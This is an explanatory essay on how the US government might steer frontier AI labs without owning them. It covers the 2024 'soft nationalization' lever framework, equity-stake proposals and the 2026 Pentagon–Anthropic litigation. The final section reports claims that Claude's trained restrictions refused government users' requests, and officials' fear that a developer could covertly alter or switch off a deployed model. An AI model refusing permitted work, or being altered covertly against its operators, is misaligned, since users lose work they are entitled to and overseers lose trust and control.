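# Soft nationalization: how the US government steers frontier AI labs without owning them

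## The 2024 argument and its list of policy levers

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in the private sector. Their managers decide what to build, when to release it and who may use it. Governments have reasons to want a say in those decisions. A model that finds software flaws can help a state defend its networks or break into someone else's, but it may be dangerous in the hands of a rival or a criminal group. The use of AI in intelligence work, military planning and the design of biological weapons raises similar worries.

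The term "soft nationalization" comes from *Soft Nationalization*, an article that Cheng and Katzke, two researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, published in August 2024. They predicted that the US government would gain control over frontier AI labs piece by piece, and would take them over outright only as a last resort. They wrote that they were not recommending any of the measures they listed or arguing for a national security approach to AI.

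The article defines total nationalization as a government turning a private company or industry into a public asset and taking full ownership and control. It defines soft nationalization in two ways. The first is the set of policy levers with which a government can increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry without taking full ownership. The second is a process in which the government increases its control over the labs one lever after another. A single reporting duty already counts as soft nationalization under the first definition. The second requires control to increase over time, and it is the only one that yields a prediction.

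Both rest on a distinction between owning a company and controlling it. Cheng explained in reply to a reader that the government could have a great deal of control over AI in cybersecurity, weapons development and efforts to deny China technology, while owning little or none of the labs and leaving most commercial uses alone. He found it unclear what ownership would add, given the legal and political difficulties it would bring.

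### The four steps

The 2024 argument has three premises. Private US labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative capabilities. Advanced AI will strongly affect national security and the global balance of power. Military and technological superiority, especially over China, is among the US government's top priorities. The conclusion is that the government will extend its control over the labs where national security is at stake.

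The opening step has the most evidence behind it, though its second half is a forecast. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke put private funding of the industry at more than $1 trillion, cited the analyst Paul Scharre's estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind American ones, and placed Chinese AI chips five to ten years behind. The gap in models has since narrowed. In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote in *The Guardian* that Chinese developers might trail the leading US labs by only a few months, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). A smaller lead gives Washington more reason to worry about China, but it also makes control over American labs less valuable, because customers who dislike the controls can go elsewhere. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review,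 includes a warning that each gain in government leverage over US models makes open Chinese models more attractive.

The national security step of Cheng and Katzke's argument was mostly a forecast when they wrote it. They warned that autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare might lead to attacks on the US population, an arms race, and accidents when a system behaves unexpectedly. They also listed economic dangers such as mass unemployment and flash crashes. There is now firmer evidence for the cyberwarfare risk. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organizations responsible for critical software.

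The claim about US priorities is an assumption about motives, though a reasonable one given decades of American policy. Cheng and Katzke drew the strong conclusion from it that the government will not slow frontier AI development unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. They treated social and economic stability as a further but weaker motive, citing Washington's past bailouts of very large companies.

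But a government that wants to win a technological race may decide to leave its leading labs alone. Cheng and Katzke use this reasoning against total nationalization, which they say policymakers would see as a threat to innovation. The goal of superiority therefore supports deregulation about as easily as it supports control. Their conclusion also depends on a premise they never quite state, that officials will come to see control over the labs as helping the country compete rather than slowing it down.

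The 2024 paper offers little direct evidence for its conclusion. It cites the October 2022 export controls, which the Biden administration used to limit Chinese access to advanced chips. Those rules reflect the government's security motive, but they bind chip sellers, not labs. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied more directly to labs. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters with the government.

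### Thirteen sets of levers

A policy lever is a specific means of control, such as a reporting duty or a board seat. Cheng and Katzke sort these levers into thirteen sets in four groups. Each set is ordered from levers close to ordinary regulation to levers closer to government command.

| Group | Set | Mildest lever | Strongest lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Oversight | Monitoring of key data and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
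| | Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government approval or appointment of executives |
| | Projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
| Operational control | Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on development above a threshold |
| | Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| | Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | A government agency as sole distributor |
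| | Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Security and containment | Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment of key staff |
| | Research | Classification of some research | Government ownership of intellectual property |
| | Cybersecurity | Incident reporting | Compulsory outside audits |
| | Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
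| Financial ownership and control | Shareholding | A minority stake of 10–25% | Full buyout |
| | Profit and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on returns or forced profit-sharing |

Cheng and Katzke ordered the levers within each set, and the order is rougher in some sets than in others. A compulsory audit is hardly harsher than a compulsory security standard, but government-run allocation of researchers is far harsher than a security clearance. Cheng and Katzke say the far end of the personnel set would involve conscription and would be unprecedented.

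They do name a precedent for most of the other levers. The liaison inside a lab is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work permanently at power plants. A joint committee of officials and managers would resemble the War Industries Board, which coordinated American industry in the First World War. They cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took into conservatorship in 2008, as the precedent for voting board seats and control over executive appointments.

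The precedents for the operational levers come largely from the regulation of dangerous goods. A license to develop advanced AI would work like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Approval of customer contracts would follow the licensing of arms exports, and a state monopoly on distribution would follow the Department of Energy's management of uranium. A ban on development would resemble the US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Among the financial levers, a minority stake would give the government some influence, and a golden share, a special class of stock, would give it a veto over major decisions. A voting majority would give it effective control while some private investors remained, as at General Motors in 2009. The precedent for a complete buyout is the railroad company Conrail in 1976.

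These cases show that the US government has used nearly every kind of lever on the list, but not that it works through them in sequence, from reporting duties to ownership, in a single industry. The ownership cases are especially poor precedents for taking over a thriving AI lab. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, General Motors and the railroads merged into Conrail were all failing, and the government stepped in to rescue them, not because they had become too powerful.

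Early readers of the article objected that the milder levers, such as contracts and routine oversight, should not be called nationalization at all. Most American industries are subject to a good deal of regulation, and nobody says that the state has softly nationalized them. One of the authors agreed. He explained that the two had tried to cover the whole spectrum of government involvement with one label, which "definitely breaks down on a case-by-case basis."

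Cheng and Katzke called the list preliminary, and it does not show which levers would survive a lawsuit. They promised a report in the following quarter on each lever's legal basis, side effects and likelihood of use, but there is no sign that it appeared. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, from March 2025, lists the August article but no such report, and Cheng's later posts concern other subjects, such as jobs that resist automation. Convergence says that researchers at the US AI Safety Institute and the legal think tank LawAI used the article.

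### An arms race in 2029

Cheng and Katzke use three invented scenarios to show how the levers might combine, without claiming that any of them is likely. The middle one, which they rate as a medium degree of control, begins in late 2029, when US intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones that can fight together without human intervention. China has done this by tying its labs closely to its defense industry and spending tens of billions of dollars, while the US government has mostly funded exploratory research and left its own labs alone. The news leaks and frightens the public, and officials fear that China, now able to overwhelm American and Taiwanese defenses, will move against Taiwan.

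The government responds with five levers:

- It expands a development partnership with the labs and requires them to put substantial resources into military AI.
- It demands security clearances for key researchers and engineers who work on frontier models or defense projects.
- It restricts the sharing of important research with people and organizations in non-allied countries.
- It places representatives on the labs' boards, with the task of making sure that the labs' work speeds up defense projects.
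- It introduces permits for the use or ownership of the most advanced AI chips, having found that the 2022 export controls did not stop smuggling.

None of the five levers comes from the financial group. The shareholders still own everything they owned before, but the labs can no longer freely choose their staff, research partners, priorities or hardware. The scenario is a good illustration of control without ownership but a weaker one of gradual escalation, because the government stays "relatively hands-off" for five years after the article came out and then pulls all five levers at once in response to a single shock.

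In the low-control scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by limiting where key researchers may work and travel, placing liaisons in the labs and increasing funding for joint research. In the high-control scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans similar private research.

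### What would confirm or refute it

Soft nationalization is hard to get wrong as a prediction because the list of levers covers almost anything Washington might do to an AI company, from demanding a report to buying it outright. The argument also allows for total nationalization as a last resort, and the 2035 scenario includes it. Cheng and Katzke do not say which levers the government will choose, which they write depends on domestic and global politics. The forecast therefore deserves little credit if one of these many outcomes happens.

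The 2024 argument includes a narrower claim that could prove false. It holds that government control over the labs grows with time, that national security drives the growth, and that the government gets what it wants without owning the companies. Good evidence would be several levers applied to the same labs, with the later ones stronger than the earlier ones and all still in force after a change of president or a defeat in court. The best evidence would be a case in which officials overruled a lab on a matter it cared about, gave security as the reason, and left its owners in place. The two disputes of 2026, over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the export order on Claude Fable 5, are therefore more informative than contracts or voluntary tests, because a company that sells to the government willingly or submits to tests it can walk away from has given up little control.

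If the government loosened its control while models grew more capable, that would count against the claim, and some loosening has occurred. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*. Those requirements were one of the mildest levers on the list and had lasted less than fifteen months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the department also shifted the body's mission from the science of AI safety toward evaluating and enhancing US innovation.

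Convergence anticipated this in its follow-up article of November 2024, *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, which warned that repealing Biden's order would end the reporting duties and predicted policies favoring industry self-regulation. The article was also firmer than the original in forecasting government control: tighter chip controls, some form of partnership between government and labs on military and intelligence AI, and eventually limits on training data, uses and customers, though perhaps not within four years. This version, in which control grows in defense and shrinks in safety, is the better forecast because it could be proved wrong in more ways.

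Self-government by the companies would be a more serious counterexample than a repealed order, because it would mean that someone other than the state was filling the gap. In the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Wu (2025) described a federal government in a "limited, backseat role," with the states leading on regulation and the industry increasingly acting as a co-regulator. Ten months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies were creating a national self-governing structure. Yet *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes a federal government that has moved away from the market and toward asserting state influence over the whole AI technology stack, mainly to win the race with China. Both accounts can be true if Washington directs chips and exports but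 leaves the safety of models to the firms. In that case, Cheng and Katzke would be right that the government wants control, but only partly right that it wants control of the labs.

The 2024 argument could also be right about government control of AI labs but wrong that national security would drive it. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control of AI, complains in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that its advocates appeal to job protection and wealth-sharing as well as to safety and security. If the government took shares in a lab to spread AI profits among the public, it would be using a lever on the list, but for a reason other than national security.

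The Cairo Review essay divides the American path into stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and evaluation. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say over some training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fall short or there is a crisis. This sequence is easier to refute than the 2024 list, because it would be contradicted if the government seized a lab or blocked a model before building up its powers of inspection. The essay concludes that soft nationalization "is already underway," partly because of reporting rules and procurement. Cheng and Katzke's first readers disputed whether these same mild levers deserved the name.

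The original article gives no timeline, but Cheng offered a rough one in the discussion that followed. He thought government involvement was at least as likely to grow over two to five years as to come in a sudden takeover. In the gradual case, officials would try many of the levers, and he thought the success or failure of those levers would probably decide whether Washington went on to total nationalization. Five years from August 2024 is August 2029.

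## Predictions and proposals of government ownership

Cheng and Katzke were replying in part to *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner had published two months earlier, in June 2024. Its fourth chapter, *The Project*, predicts that the government will take charge of the whole American effort to build advanced AI. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay speculative but a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

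### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expected officials to react late and then all at once, as they did to Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. After several leaps in capability, leading scientists, executives and officials would come to believe that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, was close. Then something would frighten Washington, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons, an AI hacking critical systems on its own, or news that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, The Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

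In this forecast the leading labs merge, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power. But Aschenbrenner wrote that The Project need not be literal nationalization. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud companies. They might also agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He added in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since they may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its bombers.

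He described his main claim as a prediction, but he also argued that The Project is the only sane option. He thought that no private company can stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon, and that competing companies will not slow down together when a safety problem appears. These are reasons to want The Project, and they support his prediction only if officials come to share them.

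Cheng and Katzke conceded in a footnote that Aschenbrenner allowed for defense contracting and voluntary agreements, but replied that most of his argument assumes a fully centralized research project led by the government. That is a fair reading, but the two views are close. A joint venture between the Pentagon and labs that stay in private hands would count as soft nationalization under Cheng and Katzke's own definition, and their list of levers includes merging key teams into a federal agency. The main disagreement is that Aschenbrenner expected a sudden change that would leave one national effort, while Cheng and Katzke expected controls to build up gradually on several labs that keep competing.

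Events so far fit Cheng and Katzke's prediction better than Aschenbrenner's, though the period he predicted has only just begun. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI," but no merger of the labs has followed. Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find software flaws, came close to the kind of frightening demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the government has since turned to controls on model releases.

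### Three reasons against total nationalization

Cheng and Katzke gave reasons to think the government will not take the labs over completely. They wrote that policymakers would expect a takeover to damage innovation by removing the competitors, incentives and variety of approaches that put American labs ahead. They added that Washington had favored private enterprise since the 1980s and that nationalization would require a massive ideological shift.

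The ideology has turned out to be weaker than they thought. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds ownership stakes in roughly 20 private companies. But buying some shares in a chipmaker leaves its managers and rivals in place, so it is poor evidence that officials would risk ending competition between AI labs.

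A more practical version of the argument about innovation comes from the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that the government could seize chips, data centers and model weights but not the knowledge of the staff. Researchers have learned much of it from experience and never written it down, such as which experiments to trust and why a training run failed. Many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to quit, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them join a rival. Meta hired top people from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still failed to catch up.

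jhallard illustrates the danger with an invented dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The staff do the work, but slowly. Three or four key people leave within about a month, reorganizations slow down the remaining teams, and investors begin to worry about political risk. Anthropic can then no longer raise enough money to pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government rescues it in return for board seats. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

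The scenario is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Meta's experience suggests that expensive hires are not enough to build a leading lab, but it doesn't show that a leading lab collapses when some of its staff leave. OpenAI remained at the frontier after losing the senior employees who founded Anthropic. The argument also applies to the harsher levers of soft nationalization, which could drive researchers away just as a seizure could. In jhallard's story, the damage begins with an order to change a model, when the government owns nothing.

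The staff's power may not last either, as jhallard acknowledges, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may break under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor. The government could therefore get control by waiting until the research is automated.

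Cheng and Katzke's second reason was that a takeover would face unprecedented legal, political and practical obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI labs were tightly integrated with the rest of their businesses. Many takeover scenarios would also involve the chipmaker Nvidia, then worth $3 trillion. This argument is convincing for Google DeepMind but less so for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are separate companies, and the government could own one of Nvidia's customers without owning Nvidia. A takeover would still be very expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel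 mills without authority from Congress. Both obstacles would shrink if Congress were willing to authorize and fund a takeover.

Akash, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection soon after the article appeared. Akash did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, but thought that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as a normal technology. Akash argued that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, it would find a way around the economic and legal problems, and the result would be full nationalization or something no different in practice.

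The authors replied that controlling the labs is different from owning them, and that policymakers think about current security threats while AI researchers think about superintelligence. Closing that gap might take three to five years, which would leave time for the milder levers. This is a good answer about timing, but the authors accept that the process could end in total nationalization, which is much of Akash's point. Their distinction between control and ownership also does little to answer him, since he had already said that the two might look the same in practice. The legal and practical obstacles are therefore a good reason to expect no takeover as long as officials regard AI as an important industry, but they would be a weak reason if officials came to regard it as an emergency.

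The third reason was that milder measures would give the government what it needs. Whether they would depends on its goal. Security rules and limits on customers might be enough to keep the best models out of Chinese hands. But Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow for the final stage, when officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run because of ambiguous safety results while China was catching up. He compared this to fighting a war. The politicians who called for public ownership in 2026 mostly wanted a share of the money, which reporting duties and security clearances cannot provide.

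### Government shares in AI companies

The main precedent is Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that the government has often obtained its stakes this way, asking for shares in return for federal money that it was originally supposed to provide without receiving shares. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, during a broad rally in chip stocks.

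On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He described this as making the public a partner in the AI revolution. The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children.

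OpenAI had helped start the discussion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials, and in April the company published a proposal for a public wealth fund. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its equity, worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation. Other leading labs would give the same share, and the fund might resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

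A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI "very preliminary." A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act does not cover AI labs. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not in similar talks. As of December 2026, no agreement on the OpenAI stake has become public.

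Even if the proposal went ahead, a 5% stake would give the government very little control. It is half the smallest stake on Cheng and Katzke's list, and other owners could easily outvote it. The larger Intel stake came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Special rights matter far more than the number of shares. The government has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which Nippon Steel of Japan bought in 2025. It used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as Adam Thierer notes in an R Street Institute essay.

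A stake without such rights might weaken the government's control. It would give officials a financial reason not to limit the release of an OpenAI model, since a delay could lower the value of the public's shares. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favor with the administration, which would mean OpenAI was seeking influence over its regulator.

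### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a much larger stake that carries control. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies in newly issued shares until a public fund holds 50% of their equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's percentage. The tax would also apply to later share issues, so the company could not dilute the public's half. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large models. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, which deals with the integration problem that Cheng and Katzke raised.

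A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties. Half of the votes is just short of a majority, but it is enough to block any decision that needs one. If the other half were spread among many investors, the commission would usually get its way. This arrangement would give the commission control of the companies, close to the strongest of the shareholding levers.

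Sanders gives mainly non-military reasons. He argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the profits and be able to slow the technology down. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual payout would provide more than $1,000 for every American. That is correct if the June 2026 valuations hold, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. The valuations are the weak point because OpenAI's internal projections, which Lichtenberg cites, show losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

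Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but not the 50% figure, Euronews (2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the conversation. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18 with no official cosponsors, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

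### Advocates and opponents of full public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies only if they fail as businesses. They think this could well happen because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open-source developers give similar ones away. The government would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

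This proposal fits American precedent better than any other, because past takeovers were also rescues. It would be cheaper than buying a successful lab, and shareholders would have less to defend in court. It is weaker on keeping staff, because Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, yet they also want to preserve the "remarkably talented" scientists and engineers who make the labs valuable. That could work if the whole industry had collapsed and the staff had nowhere better to go, but many would probably leave if Google or a foreign lab were still hiring.

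In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should confiscate AI labs without waiting for them to fail or paying for what it takes. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and its ownership a "sovereignty question." He published the essay in November, after readers had mistaken an earlier version for a call to bail the companies out. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks private executives should not control something so dangerous, but he also distrusts the security state and wants to take AI from it. He does not explain in the essay's opening argument why a confiscated lab would be safer in the hands of that same state. He proposes to use the Defense Production Act, but confiscation without payment would run into the constitutional duty to compensate owners.

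Thierer rejects all of these plans, including small equity stakes. He calls such stakes "soft" nationalization, a narrower use of the term than Cheng and Katzke's. In his R Street Institute essay, he argues that when a government owns part of an industry, its officials start to protect that industry from competition. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to reform the agency, concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help consumers. Thierer also warns that a government with a share in AI companies could influence what their models tell people. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

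The warning about speech deserves serious attention, and the U.S. Steel case shows that an administration will use special ownership rights when it has them. But Thierer's main example of political pressure on speech involves no ownership. He describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. If the government can pressure a television network through licensing power alone, keeping it from buying shares will not be enough to protect an AI lab. Taxes would meet the demand for a share of the profits with less of this danger, though they would not give the public the say over AI that Bernie Sanders wants.

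China has less reason to debate seizing its labs. Many of its leading AI developers are private companies too, but the state decides which models they may offer to the public, influences their access to computing power and buys their products. Companies this dependent on the state can hardly refuse its demands, so owning them would add little to its control and might weaken the competition that makes them useful. Cheng and Katzke predicted this kind of control without ownership for the United States, but an American lab can refuse a government demand and challenge it in court.

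## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, and within two weeks it sued the government for blacklisting it. The two sides had worked together without trouble until then. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

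The military version of Claude's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets on its own. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also argued that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data on Americans, which is why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. The Pentagon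 said it had no interest in either use, so the two sides were mostly fighting over who would decide how the military could use Claude.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the clause in all Pentagon AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

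### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the DPA lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willful refusal is a crime, and a company that obeys is protected from lawsuits over the customer orders it delays as a result. President Trump used this power in 2020 to make General Motors give priority to government orders for ventilators.

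Lawyers doubted that the Defense Production Act would settle a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude on conditions, and was not putting other customers ahead of the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two exceptions were regular terms, since they had been in its military usage policy from the start. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means prices and payment, and that a power to compel acceptance would have little effect if the supplier could write the conditions.

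An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend. It would have required Anthropic to make a new product, and the company could have objected on free speech grounds to being forced to rewrite the principles it trains into the model. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so he did not have to defend either kind of order in court.

### Two bans and two designations

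At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

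The formal designations followed on March 3. A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts on security grounds. The legal publication Lawfare identified only one earlier public use, in September 2025, of the two laws that Hegseth invoked.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, began as a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2011. Congress feared that the globalization of the technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and from the equipment that contractors provide for them. The secretary can use this power only to address the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system.

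The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any agency bar a supplier from that agency's information technology contracts and bar contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. The risk it covers may come from "any person" who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both laws require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

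| Government action | Whom it restricts | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Every company that does business with the military | Blocked, after the government conceded it had no legal basis |
| Designation under § 3252 | The Pentagon and suppliers of its national security systems | Struck down in August |
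| Designation under § 4713 | The Pentagon and contractors in their work for it | Upheld in September |

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most damaging of the four. A lab can survive losing a $200 million contract, but many large American companies sell something to the military, and Hegseth was telling all of them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions.

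### The California ruling

Lin suspended the two bans and the § 3252 designation in March and ruled against them on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. The government could still have won by showing that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had refused in private.

In the Northern District of California opinion, Judge Lin gave several reasons why the government had failed to show this. The two exceptions had been in force for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the contract talks, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei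 that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers also described a fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government then argued that Anthropic could send a malicious update, but many software suppliers could in theory attempt that.

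The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, the wrong official had assessed the risk, and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, a change Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Only the federal appeals court in Washington may review a designation under § 4713, so Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a separate case. On April 8 the court refused to suspend it while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the radio station WFMD.

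On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

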